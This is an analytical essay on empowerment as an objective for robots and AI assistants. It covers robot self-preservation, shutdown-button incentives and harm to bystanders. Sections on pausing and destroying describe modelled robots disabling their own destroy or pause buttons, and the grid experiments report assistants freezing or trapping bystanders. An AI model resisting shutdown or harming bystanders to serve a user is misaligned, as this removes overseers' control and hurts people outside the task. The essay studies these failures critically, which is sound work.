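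Stephen Zhao argues that human empowerment is not safe to maximise because it can conflict with what people want. One of Zhao's examples is a person who wants to die but cannot, and who feels worse and worse. Many people would want a robot to prevent a suicide, at least until the person could get help, but a robot that maximises empowerment would do so because death removes options, and it would give no weight to the person's distress.

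The conflict also arises in ordinary life, because people give up options to get things they value. The essay *Empowerment is (almost) all we need* acknowledges that a machine guided purely by empowerment would always choose long-term options over a short-term gain. It calls taking such a gain "spending" empowerment, and gives this limitation as the reason for "almost" in its title. Franzmeyer and colleagues' helper made the same mistake when it kept the leader out of a dead end that contained the leader's goal.

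Heitzig and Potham's robot has one advantage here because it expects mistakes and sometimes asks for confirmation. When there is time, asking could help it distinguish a mistake from a deliberate choice. But once the climber had confirmed the decision, the robot would still count only the options at stake, and could not recognise that the climb mattered more to the person than those options. A longer horizon would make the robot more protective, since an early death would then eliminate more of the climber's options. To respect the choice, the robot would need some measure of what the person wants, or a rule about when an adult may refuse protection.

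### Pain, insults and privacy

A robot guided by human empowerment has no reason to avoid giving someone a headache or insulting them, unless the pain is bad enough to interfere with what the person can do. A headache need not stop a person from walking around, and an insult changes what they hear but not how much they can control.

Salge and Polani's answer to missing harms is to model the person's senses better, and the obvious step would be to add pain to the senses in the model. This doesn't work, because the formula ignores whether a sensation is pleasant. Compare three people on the open grid, with pain included among their senses:

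| Person | Distinguishable outcomes after one step | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Has no headache | 5 | 2.32 |
| Has a constant headache | 5 | 2.32 |
| Can switch a headache on or off while moving | 10 | 3.32 |

The robot would assign no value to curing the constant headache, and it would prefer giving someone a switch that turns a headache on and off to leaving them without pain. Goal-based power would give the same values if every combination of location and headache state counted as a possible goal. Control over pain, such as having a supply of painkillers, is valuable because people want less pain.

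Better senses would not protect someone's letters either, because a person may never sense any effect of a robot secretly reading them. A longer horizon would help if somebody later used the letters for blackmail, but not if nothing further happened, and most people would still object to the robot reading them.

Guckelsberger and colleagues suggested that game designers could forbid particular behaviours when they need the companion to be predictable. A household robot would need such a rule for letters. For pain, it would need either a rule or a separate term for how people feel, and someone would have to decide what counts as harm before writing either one.

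## Conflict between the robot and the person

Salge and Polani's robot tries to maintain both its own empowerment and the person's, but people tend to lower the robot's empowerment. A person can block the robot's path, switch it off, or do something the robot's forward model didn't predict. In each case, the robot's actions have less effect on what it senses next.

In the 2017 paper, Salge and Polani mapped this effect for a robot with the same shutdown device as in their simulation of transfer empowerment. The robot's empowerment is zero inside the shutdown distance because nothing it tries to do there has any effect. Just outside, its empowerment is low because the person might step closer. To predict the person's movement, the simulation drew 2,000 random three-step paths. When Salge and Polani used a more accurate model that assumed the person was heading for the upper left, the dark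 area of low empowerment on the map moved that way and its edge became sharper. The robot could then keep more of its empowerment near the person on the side the person was leaving.

On the grid, suppose the robot stands one cell outside the shutdown distance, so that a step towards it by the person would switch it off before it could move. The robot's one-step empowerment is 2.32 bits if it knows the person will step away and 0 if it knows they will step closer. If the two are equally likely and the robot can't tell which will happen, its empowerment is 1 bit, slightly less than the 1.16 bits it would average if it knew each time. A better model of the person therefore raises the robot's average empowerment a little and also distinguishes the moments when it is safe from those when it will be switched off whatever it does.

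### Avoiding people who are hard to predict

An agent that maximises only its own empowerment will avoid others it can't predict, as Salge, Glackin and Polani found in *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* (2013). They simulated two disc-shaped agents on an open plane, one starting in the other's path and heading towards it. The first agent chose its turns by estimating its empowerment four steps ahead, from 625 possible sequences of turns.

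Only three of the first agent's trajectories ended in a collision when the oncoming agent turned at random, but most did when the oncoming agent moved in a straight line and the first agent could predict this. Collisions in this simulation were elastic and did no damage, so after hitting a predictable agent, the first agent could still predict where each of its actions would take it.

This would be a bad way to treat people, because someone walking steadily down a corridor is easy to predict and the robot would have little reason to get out of their way. Salge and colleagues reply that the agent would avoid every collision if collisions broke its motors, and that a designer could build that assumption into its model. They accept that a program written specifically to avoid obstacles would do so better.

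Robot empowerment gives the robot a reason to stay near people only if they can do something for it within the horizon, such as repairing it. Otherwise, Salge and Polani expect it to drift away over time. The 2013 paper suggests that a longer horizon could change this, because a robot that spent time with people would learn to predict them and could later work closer to them. But locking people in a room also makes them easier to predict, and a robot that considered only its own empowerment would have no reason to prefer learning their habits.

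### One switch, two hands

Some conflicts would remain even with perfect prediction, because the robot and the person can't both determine the same outcome. Salge and Polani point out that the person's influence on the robot's position rises in exactly the area where the robot's empowerment starts to fall.

Suppose the robot and the person can both set a switch that is either on or off, and each senses only the switch.

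| Whose setting takes effect | Person's empowerment (bits) | Robot's empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Always the person's | 1 | 0 |
| Always the robot's | 0 | 1 |
| A coin toss decides, and neither can predict the other | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Splitting control by chance is fair but wasteful, since the robot's and the person's empowerment add up to only 0.38 bits. If each had a switch, each would have a full bit. A designer can remove many apparent conflicts like this by changing the room or the task. In the laser simulation there was no conflict, because the beam didn't harm the robot that blocked it. The designer has to choose between the robot and the person only when no such change is possible.

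### A strict order and a weighted sum

Asimov's Three Laws resolve conflicts between the robot and the person by strict ranking, but Salge and Polani reject this approach because even a tiny gain in human empowerment would then override everything else.

Suppose a robot with a nearly flat battery is on its charger, exactly ten steps from a person on open floor. With a horizon of ten steps, the person can reach 221 cells if the charger is free and 220 if the robot is on it, so leaving the charger would raise the person's empowerment by 0.007 bits. A robot that strictly ranks the person's empowerment above its own would leave, even though it would run out of power in the next cell, just beyond the person's reach.

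A weighted sum avoids this but needs weights. The table uses the weights from the dungeon game, 0.5 for the person and 0.2 for the robot, and leaves out transfer empowerment. It also adds a case in which a forklift will crush the robot unless the robot shuts a gate, but shutting the gate would confine a person to the closed room of 3 × 3 cells.

| Horizon (steps) | Robot's choice | Person (bits) | Robot (bits) | Weighted sum |
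|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stay on the charger | 7.781 | 7.78 | 5.45 |
| 10 | Leave the charger | 7.788 | 0 | 3.89 |
| 2 | Shut the gate | 3.17 | 3.70 | 2.33 |
| 2 | Leave the gate open | 3.70 | 0 | 1.85 |
| 10 | Shut the gate | 3.17 | 7.79 | 3.14 |
| 10 | Leave the gate open | 7.79 | 0 | 3.89 |

The weighted sum keeps the robot on its charger, which is sensible. At the gate, the robot's choice depends on its horizon. With the same weights, a robot that looks two steps ahead locks the person in to save itself, while one that looks ten steps ahead leaves the gate open and lets the forklift crush the robot. A designer therefore can't justify a set of weights without also justifying the horizon. The two-step robot would also leave the gate open if the weight on its own empowerment were below about 0.07.

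Nobody has given such a justification. Guckelsberger and colleagues warned that their weights might not work in another game. One alternative they suggested was a strict order that puts the player's empowerment first, which Salge and Polani argued against a year later. The other was to evolve the weights by having a program play the game many times. That would be harder for a household robot, because somebody would first have to define what counts as a good result.

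A strict priority order works better for conditions that are either met or not. Suppose the robot's top priority is to obey a command to stop. Most of the time nobody has given that command, so all options satisfy it equally and the robot can choose among them using its lower priorities. Two options almost never give a person exactly the same empowerment, so if human empowerment came first, the lower priorities would rarely matter. A designer could create ties by ignoring differences below, say, 0.05 bits, but would then have to justify that threshold.

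### A scratch against every robot on Earth

Salge and Polani illustrate the problem with a thought experiment. A robot can either scratch one person or allow the destruction of all the robots on Earth, which are perfectly peaceful. A strict reading of Asimov's Laws would require it to let the robots be destroyed. Salge and Polani think many people would accept such a small harm to avoid a robotic "Stone Age".

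They then argue that losing the robots would matter because of its effects on people. Fewer robots would be available to carry out requests or prevent injuries, and people would have to do a great deal of work to rebuild them. This would lower human empowerment, but only over a long period. They therefore conjecture that a robot with a long enough horizon would need to maximise only human empowerment, and would still respond to people and protect itself. Robot empowerment and transfer empowerment would then be short-term substitutes for effects too far ahead for the robot to compute, and the right weights would be those that best imitated the long calculation.

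A small example shows how self-preservation could emerge. A person is shut in the 3 × 3 room, next to the door. The robot outside can open the door in one step, but must first charge for five steps. With a horizon of six steps or fewer, the robot's choice doesn't affect the person's empowerment. At six steps, this is 3.17 bits, because the person can reach only the nine cells of the room. With a horizon of seven, the person's empowerment rises to 3.32 bits if the robot charges first, because the person can also reach the cell outside the door. With this horizon, a robot that gave no weight to its own empowerment would therefore still charge.

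A more general argument supports this half of the conjecture. A machine can usually do more for its objective, whatever that is, if it keeps running. AI safety researchers have long worried about the result, and *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), by Conitzer, calls it "a common concern". But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the argument holds only if continuing scores higher than stopping, which it may not if the task is finished or another system can take over. On this reasoning, a robot that maximised human empowerment would protect itself only while it was useful and hard to replace. It would have little reason to save itself if an identical robot were available, which seems right for a tool.

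Empowerment gives less support to responsiveness. Suppose the locked room has two doors, and the robot has time to open only one. If it always opens the same door, the person can reach 10 cells within seven steps. If it opens whichever door the person points to, the person can reach 11, which raises their empowerment from 3.32 bits to 3.46. This gives the robot a reason to respond, but a robot with time to open both doors could ignore the person completely. The model must also include a sense that registers what the robot changes. If the person in the chair could direct a robot by gestures but the model covered only the person's own position, the robot's response would not raise the person's empowerment.

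A proof would need the version with reactive actions that Salge and Polani left to future work, because the robot has to wait to see which door the person points to. It would also have to specify a time horizon long enough to include the robots' usefulness but short enough that the loss still matters. Over a century, the scratch heals and people rebuild the robots, so a calculation that counted only the last sensor reading might show no difference between the two options.

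Researchers could give a simulated robot only human empowerment, lengthen the horizon step by step, and record when it starts to recharge and follow gestures. They should repeat the test with a spare robot available, to check that the self-protection disappears when nobody benefits from it. Salge and Polani reported no test of this kind.

### Pausing and destroying

If the conjecture is right, a robot devoted to people will have a reason to stop them from switching it off. Heitzig and Potham worked out when this would happen for a robot that maximises their goal-based measure of power.

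In their model, the person has $y$ bits of power while the robot is working and fewer, $x$, when it is paused or destroyed. The robot can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. Each enabled button adds one bit to the person's power because it gives them a choice. The robot expects the person to pause it with probability $p$ whenever possible, and to destroy it with probability $q$.

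Heitzig and Potham's example has $y = 100$, $x = 90$ and a discount factor of 0.99. The pause button adds one bit at all times, but pausing the robot removes ten bits for as long as the pause lasts. Under simple averaging, the robot should therefore enable the button if $p$ is below about one in ten. Their formula gives extra weight to moments of low power, which reduces the limit to about one in eleven. The destroy button also adds one bit, but a single press removes ten bits permanently. By their approximation, a robot that expects to be paused 5% of the time will leave the destroy button working only if $q$ is below about one in a thousand.

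For most values, the robot lets people pause it but prevents them from destroying it. It leaves both buttons working if people are very unlikely to destroy it, and disables both if they are almost certain to pause it. The 2025 version of the theory already listed "sometimes refusing to be destroyed or even paused" among the likely effects. As with deception, Heitzig and Potham are not sure that this is a fault.

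The exact limits are doubtful because Heitzig and Potham's proof uses a different formula from their general one. The general formula puts the number of bits in an exponent, so a loss of ten bits makes a moment count about a thousand times as heavily. The proof raises the number of bits to a power, which gives such losses much less weight. With the general formula and its parameters set to 1, the limit for the pause button in the same example drops from one in eleven to about one in a thousand, and a robot built that way would refuse to be paused in many ordinary homes.

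A stop button that works only while the robot expects people not to press it has a deeper problem. People press a stop button more often when they have stopped trusting a machine. The robot would learn that $p$ had gone up, and the button would stop working when they needed it.

Even a robot that adds nothing to what the person can do ($x$ equals $y$) disables the destroy button when $q$ is above about 1%, by the same approximation. The formula counts the person's choice between pausing and destroying the robot, and destroying it would remove that choice. The *Lunar Lander* copilot had a similar fault when it kept the craft in the air because landing would use up the player's options.

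As a partial remedy, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume a small chance that it will break down or become corrupted and start working against people. A destroy button would then have some protective value. They don't apply this remedy to the button example, so it isn't clear how large the assumed chance would have to be.

### Must a robot always accept being stopped?

Many people who work on the control of AI would not let the robot make this calculation. Microsoft's draft code requires its models to accept shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), by Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, argues that a command to shut down needs strict priority over every other task, because a valuable enough task could outweigh any finite penalty for disobedience.

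The best argument for this view is that people need a stop button most when the robot's model is wrong, and a robot that consults its model before it accepts a stop will fail in those cases. In Heitzig and Potham's example, if the robot estimated that its help was worth 20 bits when it was worth 10, it would tolerate only about half as much pausing as it would with the correct estimate. If its help was worth nothing, it would make the same calculation and never discover the mistake.

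*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reviews work by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who proved that agents meeting some conditions that seem modest will often try to prevent people from pressing a shutdown button, or to cause them to press it, even when they must give something up to do so. Caring about the distant future can strengthen that incentive, and the long-horizon conjecture requires a robot that does. Perez, a law professor, concludes that if designers can't guarantee that a machine will obey, they must rely on external controls that work without its cooperation.

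Perez also studied 1,213 reported incidents of harm from AI, which two language models had sorted. In about 80% of them, nobody stopped the system. In the cases of physical harm where a stop would have been possible, people mostly lacked the technical means to do it. This suggests that for many machines now in use, the lack of a good stop button is a more pressing problem than the risk of giving them a reason to resist it.

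Salge and Polani call the kill switch "drastic and crude", and Perez's own examples support them. In some chemical plants, an abrupt halt can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so operators have to shut the plant down in stages. Even an escalator can injure its riders if somebody stops it without cause.

A stop button also works only if somebody presses it. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. A machine that monitored what he could still do might have stopped itself. This is the strongest argument for giving machines a motive to protect people, but it supports machines stopping more often and doesn't justify a robot refusing to stop.

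Conitzer's paper makes shutdown the machine's main goal. The machine does its ordinary work only because it isn't capable enough to switch itself off, or because people have promised to switch it off afterwards. This has some appeal as a failsafe for a powerful program, but it would suit a care robot badly, because the robot would switch itself off even while lifting a patient if it could.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because a robot can stop without having its power cut. The European Union's AI Act requires that people can bring a high-risk system to a halt "in a safe state". For a robot carrying a patient, that would mean putting the patient down first. A designer could give the command to stop strict priority and use human empowerment only to choose how the robot comes to rest. The robot would compare setting the patient on the bed with setting them on the floor, but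 would not decide whether to stop.

Somebody would still have to set a time limit from outside the formula, or the robot could keep looking for a safer place indefinitely. Any fixed limit will sometimes be wrong. For example, if a robot is halfway down a staircase carrying a patient and has ten seconds to stop, it may have to put the patient down on the stairs.

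## Conflict between people

Salge and Polani's equations include only one robot and one person. If a second person enters the room, the robot treats them as part of the surroundings. It may predict where they will walk, as it would for a rolling trolley, but it places no value on what they can do.

A small change to the laser simulation shows how this could matter. A person right beside the beam gains 0.53 bits of two-step empowerment if the robot interrupts it. Suppose the robot can do so only from one cell in a corridor one cell wide, and someone else is standing in the next cell of the corridor. The robot's arrival would reduce the number of cells the second person could reach from five to three, a loss of 0.74 bits. The robot would move there anyway. If the second person were on open floor instead, they would lose only 0.24 bits, and most people would probably think the move worthwhile.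 The formula for human empowerment gives the same result in both cases.

Asimov's First Law protects every human being, but it gives no guidance when every available action, including doing nothing, lets somebody come to harm. In Asimov's early stories, such a dilemma could destroy a robot's brain. His later robots compare the harms and choose the smaller one. He eventually added a law that put humanity as a whole above any individual, but one of his robots admits that nobody can work out what this law requires. The Second Law has a similar gap because it doesn't rank conflicting orders from different people.

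Transfer empowerment doesn't determine whose orders the robot should follow either. When two people steer the same robot by gestures, each gains control at the other's expense, as did the robot and the person who shared one switch.

### Measuring a bystander's loss

Claire Yang, Claire Jie Zhang, Maya Cakmak and Max Kleiman-Weiner of the University of Washington studied this problem in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, first posted in November 2025. In one of their examples, a nurse's robot gets in a patient's way. In another, a manager's scheduling assistant keeps reserving the few meeting rooms, so colleagues can't find one. Hindering them is not the assistant's goal, but they never agreed to its presence.

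Yang and colleagues use effective empowerment in place of channel capacity. For a person $i$ in state $s$, with a horizon of $H$ steps, it is

$$E_i(s) = I(A^i_{0:H-1}; S_H \mid s),$$

where $A^i$ is the person's actual sequence of actions and $S_H$ is the state $H$ steps later. They add up the bystander's values over a whole episode, giving later steps slightly less weight, and call the total $J_B$. Bystander disempowerment is the difference between two such totals:

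$$D_B = J_B(\text{reference assistant}) - J_B(\text{trained assistant}).$$

A positive value means the bystander has less influence with the trained assistant than with the reference assistant, which acts at random in the experiments.

A person's effective empowerment can fall even when they can still reach every place. Suppose an assistant runs a lift on its own schedule and ignores the buttons. A bystander still gets to every floor eventually, but their effective empowerment falls because the buttons they press no longer affect which floor comes next.

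The program that estimates these values uses a simpler calculation than the definition does. It tries each of the person's possible first actions equally often, moves everyone at random for the other two steps of a three-step horizon, and measures how much the person's final position reveals about the first action. The person's habits therefore affect only which situations the program evaluates. The result can still be lower than the channel capacity, as it was for the robot in the corner that chose all five actions equally often.

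Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about when a bystander loses empowerment. An action is a trade-off if it leaves the user better off and the bystander worse off than the reference assistant would on average. If the trained assistant chooses trade-offs more often than the reference assistant does, and the resulting loss exceeds the bystander's other gains, the bystander ends up with less empowerment. For example, if ten extra trade-offs each reduce the bystander's empowerment by at least half a bit, the total loss is at least 5 bits. If the bystander's other gains cannot exceed 4 bits, the bystander loses empowerment overall.

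The theorem is close to bookkeeping, and nobody can use it to predict the result in a new room without knowing how the assistant will behave there. It is useful because it shows that the cause lies in the assistant's choices. A narrow corridor makes a trade-off possible, but the bystander loses only if the assistant makes that trade-off often enough.

### Four hundred small rooms

The experiments used 5 × 5 grids containing a user, a bystander, an assistant, walls and boxes. The user and the bystander each headed for a goal cell. Whenever one reached it, they earned a point and a new goal appeared in a random open cell. The assistant learned by trial and error over episodes of 50 steps, and its reward never included the bystander. One kind of assistant maximised the user's empowerment, and another inferred the user's goal and helped them reach it.

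Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each of four capability levels. The generator put boxes beside the user's starting position, so the user could benefit from help in these layouts. The table gives the percentage of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
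| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box, without having a body | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The definition includes any loss, however small. If the percentages also include small losses, an assistant that helped the bystander as often as it harmed them would score about 50%. The figures between 43% and 61% are therefore weak evidence that helping one person usually harms another, though the 96% figure is much stronger evidence that it can.

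The two objectives led to clearly different results for assistants without bodies, but in the same layouts, the differences for assistants with bodies were small enough to be due to chance. This supports the theorem's emphasis on the assistant's choices and suggests that the choice of objective matters more as assistants become more capable.

Greater capability didn't always make things worse for the bystander. When the assistant that maximised empowerment could move any box, its rate fell from 56% to 31%. Yang and colleagues suggest that it had more ways to help the user and so was less likely to get in the bystander's way. The further drop to 27% is too small to mean much.

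The ability to freeze the bystander for three steps had a very different effect on the assistant that inferred the user's goal. Yang and colleagues think that this assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's progress, and that freezing the bystander removed the noise. The other assistant assumed the bystander would move at random when it estimated the user's empowerment, so it had already accounted for the interference and had less reason to prevent it.

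That explanation is not reassuring, because a more accurate assistant might behave worse. Suppose the bystander stands two cells east of the user on open floor, with an empty cell between them. A bystander who moves at random has a one-in-five chance of taking that cell first, which lowers the user's one-step empowerment from 2.32 bits to 2.18. If the bystander can't move, it returns to 2.32 bits. An assistant that predicted this effect would have a reason to stop the bystander from moving. The assistant in the experiment seems to have behaved better partly because its estimate was too crude to show this benefit.

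### How the assistants got in the way

Yang and colleagues then looked at how the assistants behaved in some of the layouts where bystanders lost the most. With each level of capability, the assistant got in the way differently:

- An assistant that could only push boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal. It couldn't pull them back, and it then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode while the bystander kept trying to reach it. This happened when the assistant maximised the user's empowerment but not when it inferred the user's goal.
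- An assistant that could also pull boxes arranged them into a narrow gap and stood in it until the user came that way. It did not do this in every training run.
- An assistant that could move any box left a bystander trapped in a corner. The user's goal never appeared in that corner, so freeing the bystander never helped the user.
- An assistant that could freeze the bystander did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

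The assistant failed to help the trapped bystander, which counts as disempowerment only because of the reference assistant used for comparison. An assistant that moved boxes at random would sometimes have freed the bystander by accident. Compared with having no assistant, the bystander lost nothing. Choosing the reference therefore involves a moral judgment about whether a robot owes help to a stranger. Asimov's First Law answers that question directly, because its clause about inaction covers strangers too.

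### Adding the two together

The simplest remedy is to include the bystander in the assistant's objective. Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, weighted equally. They used 110 layouts in which people had to fetch a key before they could score at their goal. In 106 of them, an assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander.

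With the new objective, the bystander gained empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and showed no significant change in the rest. Bystanders also earned significantly more points, while users earned significantly fewer. In one layout described in detail, both people still did much better than with a random assistant, so the user gave up only part of the benefit of having help. Whether that is a fair trade-off depends on whose assistant it is, and Yang and colleagues note that there is no correct choice of weights. The method would also be hard to extend to a crowd, because the assistant would need to know what every bystander could do.

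They credit the idea to earlier work on "joint empowerment", but that term originally meant something else. Van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020) defined it in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* as the channel capacity from everyone's combined actions to the next state of the world. They wanted to train cooperating software agents to keep responding to one another, and they described the quantity as the group's empowerment "if seen as a single organism".

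That is reasonable for a team with one goal, but it hides conflict between people. If two people share one switch and a coin toss decides between them, their empowerment again adds up to only 0.38 bits. Their joint capacity is a full bit, because they could control the switch perfectly by always choosing the same setting, but that doesn't help either of them if they want different settings.

Neither the sum nor the joint capacity depends on how evenly people share control. If two people control one switch each, each has one bit of empowerment. If one of them takes both switches, that person has two bits and the other has none. Both quantities are two bits in either case, so a robot that maximised one of them would have no reason to stop one person from taking everything.

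### Giving the most weight to people with the least

Heitzig and Potham combine people's power in a way that does depend on how evenly they share it. If $W_h$ is person $h$'s goal-based power in bits, the power of the whole group is

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi W_h}.$$

Each person adds a penalty to the sum, and the penalty shrinks as their power grows. The parameter $\xi$, which must be above zero, controls how fast it shrinks. With $\xi = 3$, a person adds 1 with no power, 1/8 with one bit of power, and 1/64 with two bits. A person's first bit therefore removes eight times as much penalty as the second, so the robot reduces the total penalty most by helping whoever has the least power.

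They derive the formula from conditions, as they do for the power of one person. Everyone must count equally, and more power for anyone must be an improvement. Adding someone with unlimited power to the group must make no difference. Moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one must also be an improvement, if the stronger person remains at least as strong as the other. These and a few technical conditions determine the shape of the formula but not the value of $\xi$.

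The table compares ways of dividing power between two people. Only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Power of the two people (bits) | Sum | Group power, $\xi = 1$ | Group power, $\xi = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2.0 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 and 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.27 | 1.49 |
| 2 and 0 | 2.0 | −0.32 | −0.02 |

Both versions of the rule rank one switch each above one person having both. A robot with $\xi = 1$ would let one person lose half a bit of empowerment so that the other could gain two bits, but a robot with $\xi = 3$ would not.

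The protection becomes absolute in some cases. Suppose eight people have one bit each and $\xi = 3$, so their penalties add up to 1. If one person loses their last bit, that person's penalty alone rises to 1, and the other seven still add something, however powerful they become. The total is then above 1, so no gain to the other seven can make up for the loss. In general, a person's last bit is protected in this way if there are at most $2^\xi - 1$ other people, each with one bit.

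Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this may seem extreme, and defend it on the grounds that individuals have minimal rights. But the guarantee weakens quickly in a larger group, and most people wouldn't call something a right if it disappears when enough others each gain a little. With eight others instead of seven, the robot could take the person's last bit if each of the others rose from one bit to just over two. With a hundred others, a rise from 1 bit to 1.04 would be enough.

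A larger $\xi$ restores the guarantee but has drawbacks. Protecting one person's last bit against a thousand others would require a $\xi$ of about 10. At that value, the robot would choose to give one hundredth of a bit to someone with no power rather than give unlimited power to 68 people who had one bit each. A designer who wants a firm minimum for everyone might do better to write it as a separate rule.

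A robot that favours the weakest may still divide things unequally. Heitzig and Potham expect theirs to split a resource evenly unless one large share is worth much more than two small ones. Suppose two people each have no power, and a whole ladder would give either of them one bit, but half a ladder is useless. With $\xi = 3$, sawing the ladder in half leaves the group's score at −1, while giving it all to one person raises the score to −0.17, so the robot would do that.

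The two people could also take turns with the ladder, but the rule may not favour that, because it combines everyone's power at each moment before combining the moments. If the turns are so long that waiting for one is worth almost nothing, then at every moment one person has the ladder and the other doesn't, whether or not they swap. Heitzig and Potham describe an alternative that first adds up each person's power over their lifetime, which would favour taking turns. They chose to combine across people first mainly for practical reasons, including that this measures how much power people have at present.

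### Who chooses the number

The mathematics doesn't determine $\xi$, so somebody has to choose it. The robot's owner is a poor candidate, because $\xi$ limits what the robot may do for its owner to the detriment of others. The manufacturer has a similar interest, since it sells to owners rather than bystanders. This is a good reason for public rules about the choice, like those that limit machine noise in shared buildings.

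Surveys could help whoever makes the rules. The 2025 version of Heitzig and Potham's theory cites a 1999 study by Amiel, Creedy and Hurn on measuring attitudes towards inequality. Researchers could ask similar questions about options, for example how much freedom of movement one patient should give up so that ten others can have more. People would probably find bits of empowerment harder to judge than money, so the questions would have to describe particular situations.

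Buyers may find the condition that everyone counts equally harder to accept than any value of $\xi$. A robot that followed this condition would leave its owner whenever a nearby stranger had less power and the robot could help the stranger more. It would also ignore roles, which Murphy and Woods wanted robots to respect, so a patient and a visitor would have the same claim on a nurse's robot.

Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which a robot assists its own user but only takes actions that don't reduce people's combined power in the long run. This would suit a personal assistant better, and it would rule out many of the ways the assistants on the 5 × 5 grids helped their users. But sometimes no action may meet the condition, and one bystander could still lose a lot of power if enough other people gained.

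### Who is on the list

The sum in the formula runs over a list of people, and somebody has to decide who is on it. In Asimov's novels, the robots of the planet Solaria recognise only people with a Solarian accent as human, so they can hurt foreigners without breaking the First Law. A real robot could make a similar mistake if its cameras failed to detect someone lying on the floor. The scheduling assistant may never detect the colleagues who can't find a meeting room.

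Leaving someone off the list removes their protection and also raises the group's score, because each person on the list adds a penalty. With $\xi = 3$, two people with one bit each have a group power of 2 bits, while one such person alone has 3. If the robot updated its list as people entered and left the room, it would have a reason to get someone to leave. If it removed people who died, a death would raise the score.

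Heitzig and Potham avoid this by using a fixed list in their mathematics. A designer could do something similar by keeping everyone the robot might affect on the list and giving the dead a power of zero, so that a death would lower the score. New people would still be a problem, because adding a newborn child to the list would lower the score however many options the child had. That would give the robot a reason to prefer that nobody had children. Heitzig and Potham expect questions about population, and about who counts as human, to arise when a robot's decisions affect very large numbers of people, but if the list can change, these questions arise with as few as two people.
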